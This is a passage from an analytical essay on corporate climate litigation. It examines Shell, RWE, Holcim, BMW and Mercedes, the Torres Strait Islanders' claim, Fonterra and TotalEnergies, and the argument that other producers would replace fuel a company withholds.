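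Shell defends the appeal ruling. On its Dutch website, it agrees that urgent action is needed and says it has a role to play, but disagrees with Milieudefensie about the solution. It says the claim is ineffective, has no legal basis and would lead to conflicting rules in Europe if granted. Its chief executive, Wael Sawan, has said that a court ruling "would not reduce overall customer demand" for petrol, diesel and gas. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the company calls a binding target ineffective and counter-productive.

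Sawan's point about demand is broader than the Court of Appeal's ruling. The court rejected Shell's claim that it had no influence on its customers' emissions and accepted that limiting production might reduce emissions. The substitution argument succeeded because Shell could comply by reselling less, and Milieudefensie had not proved that this would reduce emissions.

The Court of Appeal presented effectiveness as an additional reason for its ruling, after finding that it could not fix a percentage, although the law firm Loyens & Loeff describes effectiveness as central in *Background of the Shell litigation*. Either reason is enough to defeat the Scope 3 claim, so Milieudefensie has to overcome both. If the Supreme Court rejected the substitution reasoning but agreed that no percentage was available, Shell would still win, but the judgment would matter a great deal for later cases because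 it would settle whether a defendant can rely on substitution in a Dutch court.

Both sides filed their final documents on 17 July 2026, according to Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026). Next, an Advocate General, who advises the court, gives an opinion that the judges need not follow. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expected the opinion in the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027, and the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026), published on a website critical of Shell, reported that the case was still pending on 13 October 2026. The Advocate General does not appear to have published an opinion by early December.

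If the Supreme Court overturns the appeal ruling, it may send the case to another court of appeal for a new decision. That could take up much of the time left before the 2030 deadline.

### The second case, on new oil and gas fields

Milieudefensie has meanwhile started another case against Shell. In March 2025 Shell told investors that it would keep expanding gas production and would not reduce its oil production. Milieudefensie says this conflicts with the duty that the Court of Appeal recognised. It first wrote to Shell in May 2025 and wrote again on 20 February 2026, as Shell records in its file on the litigation. It filed the lawsuit in April 2026, according to NL Times' *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over plans to expand natural gas production* (2026).

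The new case concerns fields that are not yet producing. Shell has an interest in 700 of them by Milieudefensie's count, as Drimble's *Milieudefensie komt met dagvaarding in tweede zaak tegen Shell* reports. The claim raises the question the Court of Appeal left open in 2024, whether investing in new fields breaches the duty of care. It also avoids the weakness that defeated the first claim, because Shell could not comply with a ban on developing new fields by reselling less of other companies' fuel.

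Shell can still argue a different form of substitution. It might sell its interests to companies that could develop the same fields, and producers elsewhere might pump more to meet demand. Milieudefensie will therefore need evidence of how much oil and gas would stay in the ground if Shell withdrew. It can cite the Court of Appeal's remark that competitors replace lost production less easily than lost sales, and the court's finding on lock-in, because a field that a company has already paid to develop can keep supplying cheap fuel for decades.

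## Civil claims against one emitter among many: RWE, Holcim, the German carmakers and Australia

The claimants in the Shell case wanted future emissions cuts and had to show what an order would achieve. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked the German power company RWE to pay only its proportional share of the cost of protecting his house from a flood. In May 2025 an appeal court accepted that a company responsible for well under 1 per cent of world emissions could owe such a payment, but dismissed his claim because the flood was too unlikely. A Swiss court has since allowed a similar claim against Holcim to proceed. Germany's highest civil court and the Federal Court of Australia have ruled against claimants, mainly because they thought the decisions at issue belonged to lawmakers and governments.

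### Lliuya v RWE: a proportional claim

Lliuya co-owns a house in Huaraz, about 25 kilometres from Lake Palcacocha, which lies 4,560 metres above sea level, beneath a melting glacier. A natural wall of glacial debris holds back the water. In 1941 the wall broke, and the flood destroyed large parts of the city and killed several thousand people. According to the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), the higher regional court that decided the case, the lake grew from just under 4 million cubic metres in 2003 to more than 17 million in 2009. The authorities drained some of the water through pipes, but by February 2016 the lake was back up to 17.4 million.

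Lliuya sued RWE in 2015 under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, a nuisance rule that protects property. An owner can demand that a "disturber" remove an interference with the property or refrain from a threatened one. According to *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, by the law firm CMS, an owner who deals with the problem himself can recover the necessary cost, regardless of fault. Lliuya therefore did not have to wait for a flood before suing.

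RWE's payment is the total cost of protection multiplied by RWE's share of emissions. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts the claim at roughly €17,000, based on a share of 0.38 per cent, which implies a total cost of about €4.5 million. Lliuya originally estimated the share at 0.47 per cent, at which €17,000 implies a total of about €3.6 million. For a project costing €4 million, the payment would depend on how RWE's share is measured, as follows.

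| Measure of RWE's share | Share | RWE's part of €4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lliuya's original estimate, for 1965 to 2010 | 0.47 per cent | €18,800 |
| Industrial emissions, the figure used in the appeal judgment | 0.38 per cent | €15,200 |
| All carbon dioxide emissions | 0.24 per cent | €9,600 |

As an alternative, Lliuya asked for RWE to lower the lake in proportion to its share. He said the lake would be safe at about 7 million cubic metres, and in early 2016 it held some 10.4 million more than that. RWE's 0.47 per cent of the excess would have been about 49,000 cubic metres, and draining only that much would have left Huaraz in almost the same danger. A payment of €15,200 would not cover the cost of a drainage system either, but others can add to it. The Hamm court held that claiming only a minimal part of the cost was not an abuse of rights, according to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation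 Brief #2/2025* (2025).

RWE objected that a company's share of emissions is not the same as its share in the melting of one glacier. It pointed to El Niño, local soot and dust, and dams built in 1974 that may have raised the lake. This is a fair criticism of the calculation, but it would only reduce the payment. If climate change accounted for only 80 per cent of the danger, for example, RWE's share would fall from 0.38 to about 0.30 per cent.

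### Why 0.38 per cent could be enough

The regional court in Essen had dismissed the claim in December 2016, largely on the small-share argument. It reasoned that the alleged flood danger would remain even without RWE's emissions. It said nobody could trace a particular harm to one source, because gases from countless sources had mixed in the air. It added that even a large emitter did not significantly increase the effects of climate change.

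Lliuya answered that RWE's emissions increased the danger, even if they did not create it alone. Without them, he argued, there would be slightly less warming, the glacier would have melted slightly less and the lake would be slightly lower. The Hamm court accepted that, if the facts were as he alleged, RWE's emissions would meet the but-for test despite the other causes. His argument depends on the harm growing with each fraction of a degree of warming, as glacier melt does, so it would not work for a harm that occurs only past a threshold.

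German law also requires "adequate" causation, which excludes freak chains of events and contributions that do not significantly increase the risk. RWE argued that its share was too small to count. The court replied that when a harm has many causes, the percentage alone is not decisive, and judges must compare each contribution with the others. Columbia Law School explains this as measuring the drop against other drops instead of against the ocean. RWE is large by that standard, as one study ranks it 42nd among the world's major corporate emitters, and the company has described itself as Europe's largest single emitter of carbon dioxide.

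This test has a lower limit, though the court did not give a number. *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (2025), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), notes that the ruling does not make every motorist liable, because only emissions that are significant worldwide count. Comparing contributors works well when a few are much larger than the rest. If a thousand companies each produced 0.1 per cent of emissions, none would stand out, and a judge would need another basis for deciding whether to hold all of them liable or none.

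The court rejected two other defences. RWE said it could not have foreseen the harm, but the judges thought a company of its size could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal might contribute to melting glaciers. RWE also said its emissions were lawful. The court answered that under section 1004 the harm to the property must be unlawful, not the conduct that causes it. Neither a German permit nor Germany's interest in a reliable energy supply obliges a homeowner in Peru to put up with a specific and imminent threat. On this point the Hamm judges disagreed with the appeal courts in Munich and Stuttgart, which had dismissed claims against carmakers because the companies had broken no law.

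### Why Lliuya lost

Section 1004 requires an existing interference or a sufficiently imminent one. The court asked how likely a flood was to threaten Lliuya's house within 30 years. Its own experts, who had examined the site, put the probability at about 1 per cent. The house stands a few metres above the city, outside the danger zone. The judges said such a low figure "rules out any serious concern of an imminent violation of rights".

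Lliuya wanted the court to multiply the risk by two to four because warming was making the mountains less stable. The court thought its experts had already taken climate change into account. It added that even then the probability would stay below 5 per cent, which was too low.

Critics found this too strict. A homeowner might reasonably pay for protection against a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, and a government might build a dam for the same reason. But Lliuya relied on a rule about imminent interference, and a court that applied it to every remote danger would greatly extend what neighbours can demand of one another. The outcome shows that a claimant can overcome the small-share argument and still lose because the risk from all emitters combined is too low.

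The findings on liability have limited authority. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) classes them as *obiter dicta*, remarks that were not needed for the result and do not bind other courts. The findings also depended on the facts Lliuya alleged. Since he failed to prove the flood risk, the court did not have to decide whether RWE's emissions had raised the lake's level. It refused leave for a further appeal. RWE (2025) said campaigners had failed to create a precedent, and that civil liability for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

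Lliuya's case against RWE took almost ten years and included a court visit to the Andes, for a claim of about €17,000. Under proportional liability, each defendant pays only a small share, but proving the danger may cost far more than that share. To recover the whole sum, a claimant would have to sue hundreds of emitters or find the rest elsewhere. Lliuya's lawyer nevertheless said she might bring a case for one of his neighbours.

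### Asmania v Holcim: cement and substitution

Four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari are suing Holcim, a Swiss company that they say produced 0.42 per cent of emissions. They want it to help pay for climate damage and for protecting the island. They also want it to cut its emissions, so unlike Lliuya they have to answer the substitution argument.

In December 2025 the Cantonal Court of Zug ruled the claim against Holcim admissible, meaning it could hear the case. Holcim had argued that the dispute belonged in politics. The judges answered that they would be deciding Holcim's obligations under private law, not climate policy in general, as de Jong and Reiff recount in *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Holcim also called the claim "random" and "arbitrary", but the court considered it normal in civil proceedings for claimants to choose whom to sue.

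According to Walker-Crawford and colleagues, the court rejected the small-share argument, saying that every contribution is essential to counteracting climate change. Holcim then argued that if it lost, its emissions would move to other cement makers. The court rejected this too, saying that other companies' emissions did not alter the merits of the claim.

That is a good reply to the argument that others will not act, but it only partly answers the substitution argument, since a competitor with equally dirty kilns might replace all the cement that Holcim stopped making. The Zug court did not have to settle how likely that was, because it was deciding only whether to hear the case. The Hague Court of Appeal accepted Shell's substitution argument after hearing expert evidence on the oil trade, so the two rulings conflict less than they seem to.

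At a trial, much would depend on how Holcim could cut its emissions. Cement makers emit carbon dioxide when they burn fuel and when they heat limestone to make clinker, the main ingredient of cement. They can emit less by replacing some of the clinker with other materials. If Holcim made the same amount of cement more cleanly, it would not lose sales to competitors unless higher prices drove customers away. An oil company can't do the same with the fuel it sells, because the fuel itself contains the carbon. Holcim has appealed, and a higher court may end the case before anyone examines this evidence.

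### The claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz

On 23 March 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, gave its first judgments in climate cases against companies. Three directors of Deutsche Umwelthilfe had sued BMW and Mercedes-Benz. They wanted the companies to stop selling new combustion-engine cars after October 2030 unless the cars added no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. They also wanted to cap emissions from cars sold between January 2022 and October 2030 at 604 million tonnes for BMW and 516 million tonnes for Mercedes-Benz.

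According to the Bundesgerichtshof's BMW judgment, *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller bezogen auf das Inverkehrbringen von Pkw mit Verbrennungsmotor* (2026), in 2019 BMW sold 2.88 per cent of the world's cars, and cars produced 7.42 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions. Multiplying the two puts BMW's share of emissions at about 0.21 per cent, if its cars emit as much as the average. That is a little over half of RWE's share of industrial emissions, though the two shares are of different totals.

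The claimants applied the argument about future freedom from *Neubauer* to a company. They argued that if BMW used up too much of Germany's carbon budget, parliament would later have to restrict their lives severely, from heating to travel. They did not claim that BMW's emissions would flood their homes or harm their health.

The Federal Court of Justice did not rely on the small-share argument, although the appeal court in Munich had mentioned BMW's 0.2 per cent share of emissions as one reason for ruling in the company's favour. The Federal Court's reasons would have applied equally to a carmaker with 20 per cent of world emissions.

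The court's first reason was that individual companies have no carbon budget. *Neubauer* had relied on a rough budget for Germany as a whole, which parliament has not divided among federal states, sectors or companies. BMW therefore had no legal limit of its own, so it could not make later restrictions inevitable by exceeding one.

The court also held that BMW would not be responsible for those restrictions, because parliament would impose them. Someone who contributes indirectly to an interference by another party is liable only if there is a further reason, usually the breach of a reasonable duty. The judges found no such breach, because BMW complied with the EU regulation that sets emission limits for new cars and bans new combustion-engine cars only from 2035.

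The court said that a company can obey public rules and still breach a civil duty of care. But the EU had written this regulation with the Paris climate goals in mind, and it covered the same sales the claimants wanted to stop. If a court imposed an earlier ban, it would undermine the legislators' decision. The judges added that only legislation could balance the many interests at stake and divide the burden of emissions cuts. In the parallel case, the Bundesgerichtshof (2026) also dismissed the appeal against Mercedes-Benz.

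Some of the claimants' alternative requests failed because they were too vague. One would have required BMW to limit its sales as far as necessary to keep warming well below 2°C. The court pointed out that the world could miss this goal whatever BMW did, and that BMW could not know how to comply. This objection resembles the argument that others will not act, but it concerns how the claim is worded, so a claimant can avoid it by asking for something within the defendant's control, such as keeping emissions below a fixed number of tonnes.

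De Jong and Reiff criticise the court for giving up so quickly on a company budget. They note that the Constitutional Court derived Germany's budget from the facts and the legal framework, although no statute had set one. The civil judges could at least have tried to do the same for BMW. The attempt might well have failed, because Germany had accepted the Paris goal as a state, while BMW had no comparable commitment from which to derive its share. De Jong and Reiff also concede that the claimants' argument was unusual, which makes the court's restraint easier to understand.

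Lawyers disagree about what the judgments mean for claims like Lliuya's. Freshfields, the law firm that represented RWE, concludes in *German Federal Court of Justice Dismisses Landmark Climate Claims* that companies that follow the rules will generally not be liable, even for past emissions. The human rights organisation ECCHR argues in its *Q&A zur Entscheidung des Bundesgerichtshofs zum vorzeitigen „Verbrenner-Aus“* that pending climate cases are unaffected.

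The BMW judgment supports neither side completely. The court said that section 1004 requires the resulting state of affairs to be unlawful, not the defendant's act, which is close to what the Hamm judges had said. It asked about a breach of duty because the feared harm would come from parliament. That reasoning does not transfer easily to a flood, because a glacier, unlike parliament, does not make independent decisions. But the court also discussed whether large emitters have a general duty of care, and in doing so gave great weight to rules written for the same danger. RWE could argue that the emissions trading law, which has covered its power stations since 2011, is such a rule.

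Further cases may clarify this. A Greenpeace-backed claim against Volkswagen, which relies on the direct effects of emissions, has reached an appeal court. The claimants against BMW and Mercedes-Benz have said they may take their cases to the Constitutional Court.

### Pabai v Commonwealth: a defeat in negligence

In 2021, Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai sued the Australian federal government for negligence in a class action on behalf of their fellow Torres Strait Islanders. They come from Boigu and Saibai, low-lying islands near Papua New Guinea where the sea floods homes, gardens and graves. They argued that the government owed the islanders a duty of care to set emissions targets in line with the best available science, and to protect the islands properly against the sea, including with sea walls.

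Justice Michael Wigney of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the case on legal grounds on 15 July 2025, though he accepted much of the islanders' factual argument. He found that climate change was already doing serious damage to the islands, and that the government had given no real consideration to the best available science when it set its targets in 2015, 2020 and 2021.

The judge held that the government owed them no duty of care in negligence. A national emissions target is a matter of high government policy, in which ministers weigh the climate against the economy, energy supply and international relations. Australian courts do not hold such decisions to the reasonable-person standard they apply to drivers and employers. The claim about sea walls faced a similar problem because it concerned how the government spends public money.

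Australia's small share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, about 1 per cent, mattered on causation. The judge considered only the extra emissions that stricter targets would have prevented, rather than all of the country's emissions. He found that this excess had raised the global temperature by an almost immeasurable amount. Even if stricter targets had saved 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for ten years, for example, they would have avoided only about 0.00045°C of warming. He was not satisfied that the actual increase had materially contributed to the islanders' losses.

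The islanders also claimed for the loss of *Ailan Kastom*, their customs and traditional way of life, which depend on the islands and the sea around them. The judge held that Australian negligence law does not compensate people for this loss.

The islanders persuaded the judge that their government had disregarded the science, but still failed on duty, causation and the kind of loss they had suffered. The absence of a duty was enough to defeat the main claim. Even if a later court recognised a duty, the ruling on causation would be an obstacle. That ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Urgenda*, because almost any country could use it to excuse an inadequate target.

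Different legal bases explain much of the contrast. In *Urgenda*, a real risk was enough under the human rights convention. The islanders relied on negligence, which requires the breach to have caused damage, and Australia has no national bill of rights they could have used instead. The Hamm court applied a property rule and compared RWE's total emissions with those of other companies. RWE's share would have been much smaller if the court had counted only the emissions the company could have avoided by acting reasonably.

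Justice Wigney said the law would stay as it was unless appeal courts developed it or parliament changed it. He was sitting alone at first instance, so his ruling does not bind higher courts.

### Smith v Fonterra: parliament ends the case

New Zealand's courts had been more willing to let a claim go to trial. Michael Smith sued seven companies, including the dairy company Fonterra, a steelmaker, a coal-mining company and a fuel supplier. He relied on public nuisance, negligence and a proposed new duty to stop contributing to climate change, and he drew on tikanga Māori, the values and norms that guide Māori conduct. The companies replied that he had not explained how tikanga could create a claim in tort, and that the matter was for parliament. The Supreme Court let all three claims continue, but the Act of August 2026 barred them before trial.

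The Act did not depend on the small-share argument, since it protects large and small emitters alike. In Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026), the school's director of climate litigation, Maria Antonia Tigre, criticises the decision. She argues that courts elsewhere have recognised company duties but mostly left companies to decide how to meet them, and that New Zealand therefore closed off even a modest form of accountability.

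The German carmaker judgments offer some support for the Act, because they treat dividing the climate burden as a task for legislators. But the German court was protecting a regulation that limits emissions from the cars in dispute. New Zealand has an emissions trading scheme, but the Act bars tort claims over greenhouse gases whether or not any rule limits the emissions a claimant complains about.

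## TotalEnergies and the duty to prevent what a company contributes to

German and Australian judges had left emissions cuts to lawmakers and governments. In France, parliament had already passed a law requiring large companies to guard against serious harm from their activities. On 25 June 2026, a Paris court held that this law covers climate change and that the oil and gas company TotalEnergies must plan for the emissions of customers who burn its fuel. The court did not require proof that the company had caused a particular flood or heatwave, but it refused to say how much the company must cut emissions.

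### France's duty-of-vigilance law

The law dates from March 2017. In the debates over it, members of parliament repeatedly cited the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh full of workshops making clothes for international brands. The collapse killed more than a thousand people. The law applies to companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, as Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) explains. Each must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The plan covers harm resulting from the activities of the company, its subsidiaries, and their regular suppliers and subcontractors.

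A plan starts with a map of the risks, ranked by importance. The company must then check its subsidiaries and suppliers, take suitable measures against the risks, give people a way to report them, and monitor whether the measures work. If the company still has not complied three months after a formal notice, anyone with a legal interest can ask a court to order it to do so.

The duty is an obligation of means, so a company must take reasonable steps but need not succeed. A claimant can win by showing that the company's plan is inadequate, without showing that a better plan would have prevented a particular harm.

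Notre Affaire à Tous, other environmental associations and several local authorities sued TotalEnergies in January 2020. The parties then spent four years arguing about who could sue. According to Columbia Law School, a judge dismissed the case in 2023 partly because the alleged damage affected the whole world rather than the municipalities' territory in particular. In 2024 an appeal court reversed the dismissal for four associations and the City of Paris, which had shown that it was especially vulnerable to climate change.

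### The company's defence

According to the Paris Court of Justice's *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026), TotalEnergies argued that the law was meant for specific dangers that a company can control, such as an unsafe factory. It also argued that climate change is global and has many causes, that no company can stop it alone, and that the Paris Agreement binds only states. The public prosecutor, who gave an opinion in the case, agreed that the law did not extend to climate change.

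At the hearing in February 2026, the company also made the small-share argument. According to an AFP report in Terra Daily, one of its lawyers said that TotalEnergies accounts for less than 2 per cent of global production and that if it shut down, "global warming would still continue".

TotalEnergies also argued that it does not control the Scope 3 emissions from its fuel, because customers burn it. It added that each tonne in its Scope 3 accounts also appears in somebody else's Scope 1 accounts, so counting it again would not reduce the amount of gas in the atmosphere.

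The dispute over Scope 3 mattered because the group's plan left those emissions out, and they made up about 91 per cent of its total. In 2024 it reported 342 million tonnes of Scope 3 emissions and 34 million tonnes of Scope 1 and 2. Notre Affaire à Tous (2026) puts the combined 376 million tonnes at nearly 1 per cent of world emissions. If all of it were carbon dioxide, one year's emissions would add about 0.00017°C of warming on the IPCC's central estimate. The lawyer was therefore right that warming would continue without TotalEnergies.

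Leaving out Scope 3 also made the plan's targets look better than they were. The plan aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050, but only for Scopes 1 and 2. The company expected its Scope 3 emissions to rise to about 400 million tonnes by 2030. Halving its Scope 1 and 2 emissions over the same period would cut 17 million tonnes, while its customers' emissions would rise by 58 million.

### From the barrel to the atmosphere

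The court rejected the argument that climate change is too large and has too many causes for the law to cover. In paragraph 135 it accepted that the law does not make companies answer for all the climate risks humanity has created since the Industrial Revolution. But the statute again imposes partial responsibility, here on a company. Under paragraph 136, a company must take preventive action, according to its circumstances, against the serious risks to which its own activities contribute.

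The court took the idea of contributing to harm from guidelines for multinational companies issued by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Parliament had used these guidelines as a model. Under them, companies should avoid causing harm or contributing to it, and greenhouse gas emissions are expressly treated as an environmental impact. The word "contribute" does not appear in the part of the law that defines a plan's scope, where the wording is harm "resulting from" a company's activities.

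On Scope 3, the court asked whether the emissions from burning the group's fuel "result" from its activities, which in ordinary French means that the emissions are a consequence of those activities. The court found that they are. Its main reason, in paragraph 175, was that once a company has extracted a barrel of oil, refined it and put it on the market, somebody will burn it and use up a measurable part of the carbon budget. Where and when this happens makes no difference to the climate. The court cited similar findings by other courts, including the UK Supreme Court in *Finch*, a case about an oil well in Surrey.

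The court's word "inevitably" is a little too strong, because some oil ends up as plastic or asphalt. But most of it becomes fuel, and TotalEnergies could hardly deny that it expected customers to burn the petrol it sold.

The court also relied on the company's influence over these emissions. TotalEnergies had reported them since 2016, and it acknowledged that it could affect them through its investments and the mix of energy it sells (paragraph 181). The court concluded in paragraph 182 that Scope 3 emissions were among the harmful effects of the group's own activities. It therefore did not matter that the law mentions suppliers and subcontractors but not customers.

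The court found double counting useful because each company along the chain has some influence over the same tonne of emissions, and several can act on it at once. That is a good reason to include Scope 3 emissions in a plan.

The court did not address the substitution argument, which is that another producer would supply the oil if TotalEnergies left it in the ground. Paragraph 175 is about a barrel the company has already extracted. The claimants had argued that the court did not need to consider substitution, because a company must do its part whether or not anyone can verify the effect worldwide. The court could leave the question open because it was ordering a better plan, not a cut in production.

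### Has contribution replaced causation?

Rocha, in *From Causation to Contribution*, argues that the judgment bases responsibility on contribution and influence. On her reading, a company may have to exercise due diligence over harm done through other people's actions if its own activities contribute materially to that harm and it has some power to affect the outcome, even without full control. She adds that this is not tort liability, since the law concerns how a company manages risks.

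Other readers give causation a larger role. NYU Stern's *TotalEnergies* (2026) finds a two-part test in the judgment: how strong the causal link is between production and customers' emissions, and how far the company can influence those emissions. The law firm Hausfeld's *A hot summer for climate due diligence* also says that Scope 3 emissions count only where there is a sufficient causal link.

The text supports this second reading, since paragraph 157 calls for a concrete assessment of "the strength of the causal link" between the group's production and the emissions from its products. But there are two causal links. The court required strong evidence of the first, between selling fuel and the carbon dioxide in the air. It required no proof of the second, between that carbon dioxide and a particular drought or flood, only that the emissions contribute to a recognised danger. Rocha is therefore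 right about the second link, which usually defeats climate claimants under the but-for test.

The Hague Court of Appeal had based Shell's duty on similar conditions, including a significant contribution. The Paris court did not say how large a contribution must be. It had less need to, because the French law already excludes companies with too few employees. But the number of employees is a crude measure of a company's contribution, since an oil trader with 2,000 employees could sell as much fuel as a much larger company without having to produce a plan.

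NYU Stern suggests that the ruling might extend to any company whose customers produce significant emissions by using its products. That seems plausible for carmakers, whose petrol cars emit carbon dioxide whenever people drive them. The reasoning is weaker for a product that most customers use harmlessly and a few misuse, because the harm then depends much more on the customer's choices. A claimant would have to rely more on the seller's influence, for instance over the product's design.

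### A plan without a target

The claimants wanted much more than a complete list of risks. This is how the court dealt with their main requests.

| What the claimants asked for | What the court did |
|---|---|
| Scope 3 emissions in the map of risks | Ordered this within six months |
| Measures to deal with those emissions | Ordered the company to include some, but left the choice to the company |
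| Cuts by 2030 of 37 per cent for oil and 25 per cent for gas, from 2010 levels, and no new fields | Said it had no power to dictate specific measures or set a target |
| Measures under the Civil Code to prevent ecological damage | Postponed its decision |
| A daily fine for delay | Imposed none |

The claimants had drafted their requests more carefully than Milieudefensie had in its first case against Shell. TotalEnergies could meet the percentages by cutting either production or emissions, but the claimants also asked for measures that avoided selling off assets, which would have stopped the company from meeting a target by selling its wells to another producer.

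The court did not consider whether such cuts would work. It held in paragraphs 215 to 219 that parliament had left the choice of measures to companies, and that a judge may check a company's plan but not write it. It added in paragraph 220 that the 1.5°C limit is a goal that states set for themselves. The Hague Court of Appeal had declined to set a percentage cut for Shell because the science did not establish one. In Paris the obstacle was the court's powers, so better science would not have helped the claimants.

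Mahmud (2026), in *Recognition Without Remedy*, is sceptical about the result and fears that the court will approve whatever plan the company submits. She connects the judges' restraint to the company's arguments that its share is small and that cuts would only shift demand to state-owned producers. She writes that every company can use such arguments if courts accept them as reasons to withhold orders.

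Her worry about enforcement is reasonable, but the judgment gives her explanation little support. The paragraphs she cites for the second argument summarise the company's case and do not mention other producers. The court itself refused to set a target because of the wording of the law and the parliamentary debates, and those reasons would have applied equally to a company with half the world's oil. Parliament could remove the obstacle by giving judges wider powers.

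The court will also be able to check the measures against paragraph 218, which requires them to be reasonable, concrete, consistent and suited to the risks on the map. The claimants had complained that the existing measures mainly raised awareness and trained employees and suppliers. It would be hard to argue that training is suited to a risk of 342 million tonnes a year. In Verfassungsblog's *Mapping the Future* (2026), Lehmen expects the main dispute in the second round to be over what counts as reasonable.

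In a statement on the day of the judgment, TotalEnergies (2026) welcomed the court's refusal to order production cuts and said it would draw on its sustainability report to add Scope 3 to its plan. The report includes a target of cutting the carbon intensity (emissions per unit) of the energy the company sells by 25 per cent between 2015 and 2030. A company that made this cut while selling 40 per cent more energy would emit 5 per cent more in total. Judges could ask whether such a target is a suitable response to the risk without setting their own.

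How far they will go is uncertain. Columbia Law School sees two defensible readings. The court may check only whether the measures comply with the law, or it may find that it cannot judge them without comparing them with recognised climate pathways. The first reading fits paragraphs 219 and 220 better. But in the formal order at the end of the judgment, the court rejected only the claims under the law's separate article on liability, and left the others undecided until the company has completed its plan.

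### The claim for ecological damage

The claimants also relied on Article 1252 of the Civil Code, under which a court may order reasonable measures to prevent or end ecological damage. They argued that a preventive claim needs less proof than a claim for damages, and that it is enough if the measures could help prevent or reduce the damage. TotalEnergies replied that its activities were lawful and that the claimants must prove both a fault of its own and a direct and certain causal link. It also said the measures would not prevent the damage, because global warming depends on total emissions, not those of one company.

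The court did not rule on any of this. It said in paragraph 253 that it could not decide the claim until it knew what measures the company would take under the vigilance law. Torre-Schaub's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) nevertheless credits the court with recognising that the two sets of rules form a common framework for prevention. The paragraphs she cites only record an earlier ruling by the Court of Appeal that claimants may use both sets of rules, and that one claim might become pointless once the court has decided the other.

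If the court reaches this claim, TotalEnergies will be better placed to make the substitution argument. Article 1252 requires measures suited to preventing damage, so the judges may have to ask how much oil and gas would stay in the ground if the company produced less. The claimants would then need the kind of market evidence that Milieudefensie lacked in The Hague.

### The appeal

On 27 July TotalEnergies (2026) announced it would appeal. It argues, as the public prosecutor did, that climate change falls outside the law, and that the law does not cover customers. It says it does not decide whether a motorist drives a petrol or an electric car. That is true, but the lower court relied on influence and did not claim that the company controlled its customers.

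The argument from the wording is stronger. Parliament named subsidiaries, suppliers and subcontractors and could easily have added customers. The lower court's answer holds only if emissions from a customer's engine result from the oil company's own activity, and an appeal court could decide that they don't. TotalEnergies also points out that the EU's directive on corporate due diligence leaves out customers' activities. This argument may be weaker because, as Debevoise notes, EU countries can keep stricter rules of their own.

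The appeal does not suspend the order. TotalEnergies has six months from formal service of the judgment to complete its plan, and the case returns to the Paris court on 21 January 2027.

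## Permits for coal mines and oil fields: the claim that others would produce instead

The Paris court could leave the substitution argument aside because it was only ordering TotalEnergies to write a better plan. A government deciding whether to permit a coal mine or oil field will find the argument harder to avoid, because the applicant will often say that customers would otherwise burn the same amount of fuel from somewhere else. The decisive issue in the Shell ruling was fuel that Shell only resold, whereas a permit determines whether particular coal or oil is extracted. Judges who weighed the evidence themselves have mostly rejected the claim that other producers would replace all of that fuel, though judges who could only check a government's reasoning have sometimes let the claim stand.

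### What happens when one producer withholds 100 barrels

Suppose an oil producer withholds 100 barrels and the price rises. If other producers supply six more barrels for each extra cent and customers buy four fewer, each cent closes ten barrels of the gap, so the price rises by ten cents. Other producers then replace 60 of the barrels, and the world burns 40 fewer.

More generally, if each one-cent rise in price leads other producers to supply *s* more barrels and buyers to buy *d* fewer, consumption falls by *d* / (*s* + *d*) barrels for each barrel withheld.

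| Response to each extra cent | Price rise | Barrels that others supply | Fall in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers add 8 barrels, customers buy 2 fewer | 10 cents | 80 | 20 |
| Producers add 6 barrels, customers buy 4 fewer | 10 cents | 60 | 40 |
| Producers add 4 barrels, customers buy 6 fewer | 10 cents | 40 | 60 |
| Producers add 5 barrels, customers buy as much as before | 20 cents | 100 | 0 |

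Only the last row shows perfect substitution, and it requires customers who buy the same amount at any price. Substitution would also be perfect if other producers could supply unlimited oil without charging more. Neither condition is realistic over the life of an oil field.

Economists estimate the fraction from elasticities, which measure how much supply or demand changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. The UN Environment Programme's 2019 *Production Gap Report* concluded from such studies that each barrel left undeveloped in one region cuts world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels over the longer term. Milieudefensie's experts had cited the same range for the United States. In a 2014 study of the planned Keystone XL pipeline, Erickson and Lazarus estimated that each extra barrel of production would raise consumption by about 0.6 barrels.

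The range is wide because the result depends on how easily buyers and producers can respond to a change in price. A driver cannot replace a petrol car immediately, but over ten years a high oil price may persuade her to buy an electric one. Producers also need time to drill new wells, though those with spare capacity can raise output sooner. If a group of large exporters used spare capacity to hold the price steady, it could replace almost everything that a smaller producer withheld.

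Since the fraction depends little on the producer's size, a company cannot prove substitution merely by showing that its field is small.

Withholding fuel can also raise emissions, even if less is burned overall, because the replacement may be dirtier. *Cancelling Jackdaw and Rosebank will increase UK emissions*, a commentary on two British offshore fields, argues that cancelling them would increase imports and so raise emissions worldwide. For oil, this would happen only if other producers replaced nearly every barrel. Suppose that burning a barrel releases 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and that producing it releases 10 kilograms at a clean field and 40 kilograms elsewhere. Withholding 100 clean barrels would raise emissions only if other producers replaced more than 93 of them. The argument is more plausible for gas, because power stations may burn coal instead, which emits about twice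 as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity. If wind power replaces the gas, emissions fall.

### Gloucester Resources: a judge who decided afresh

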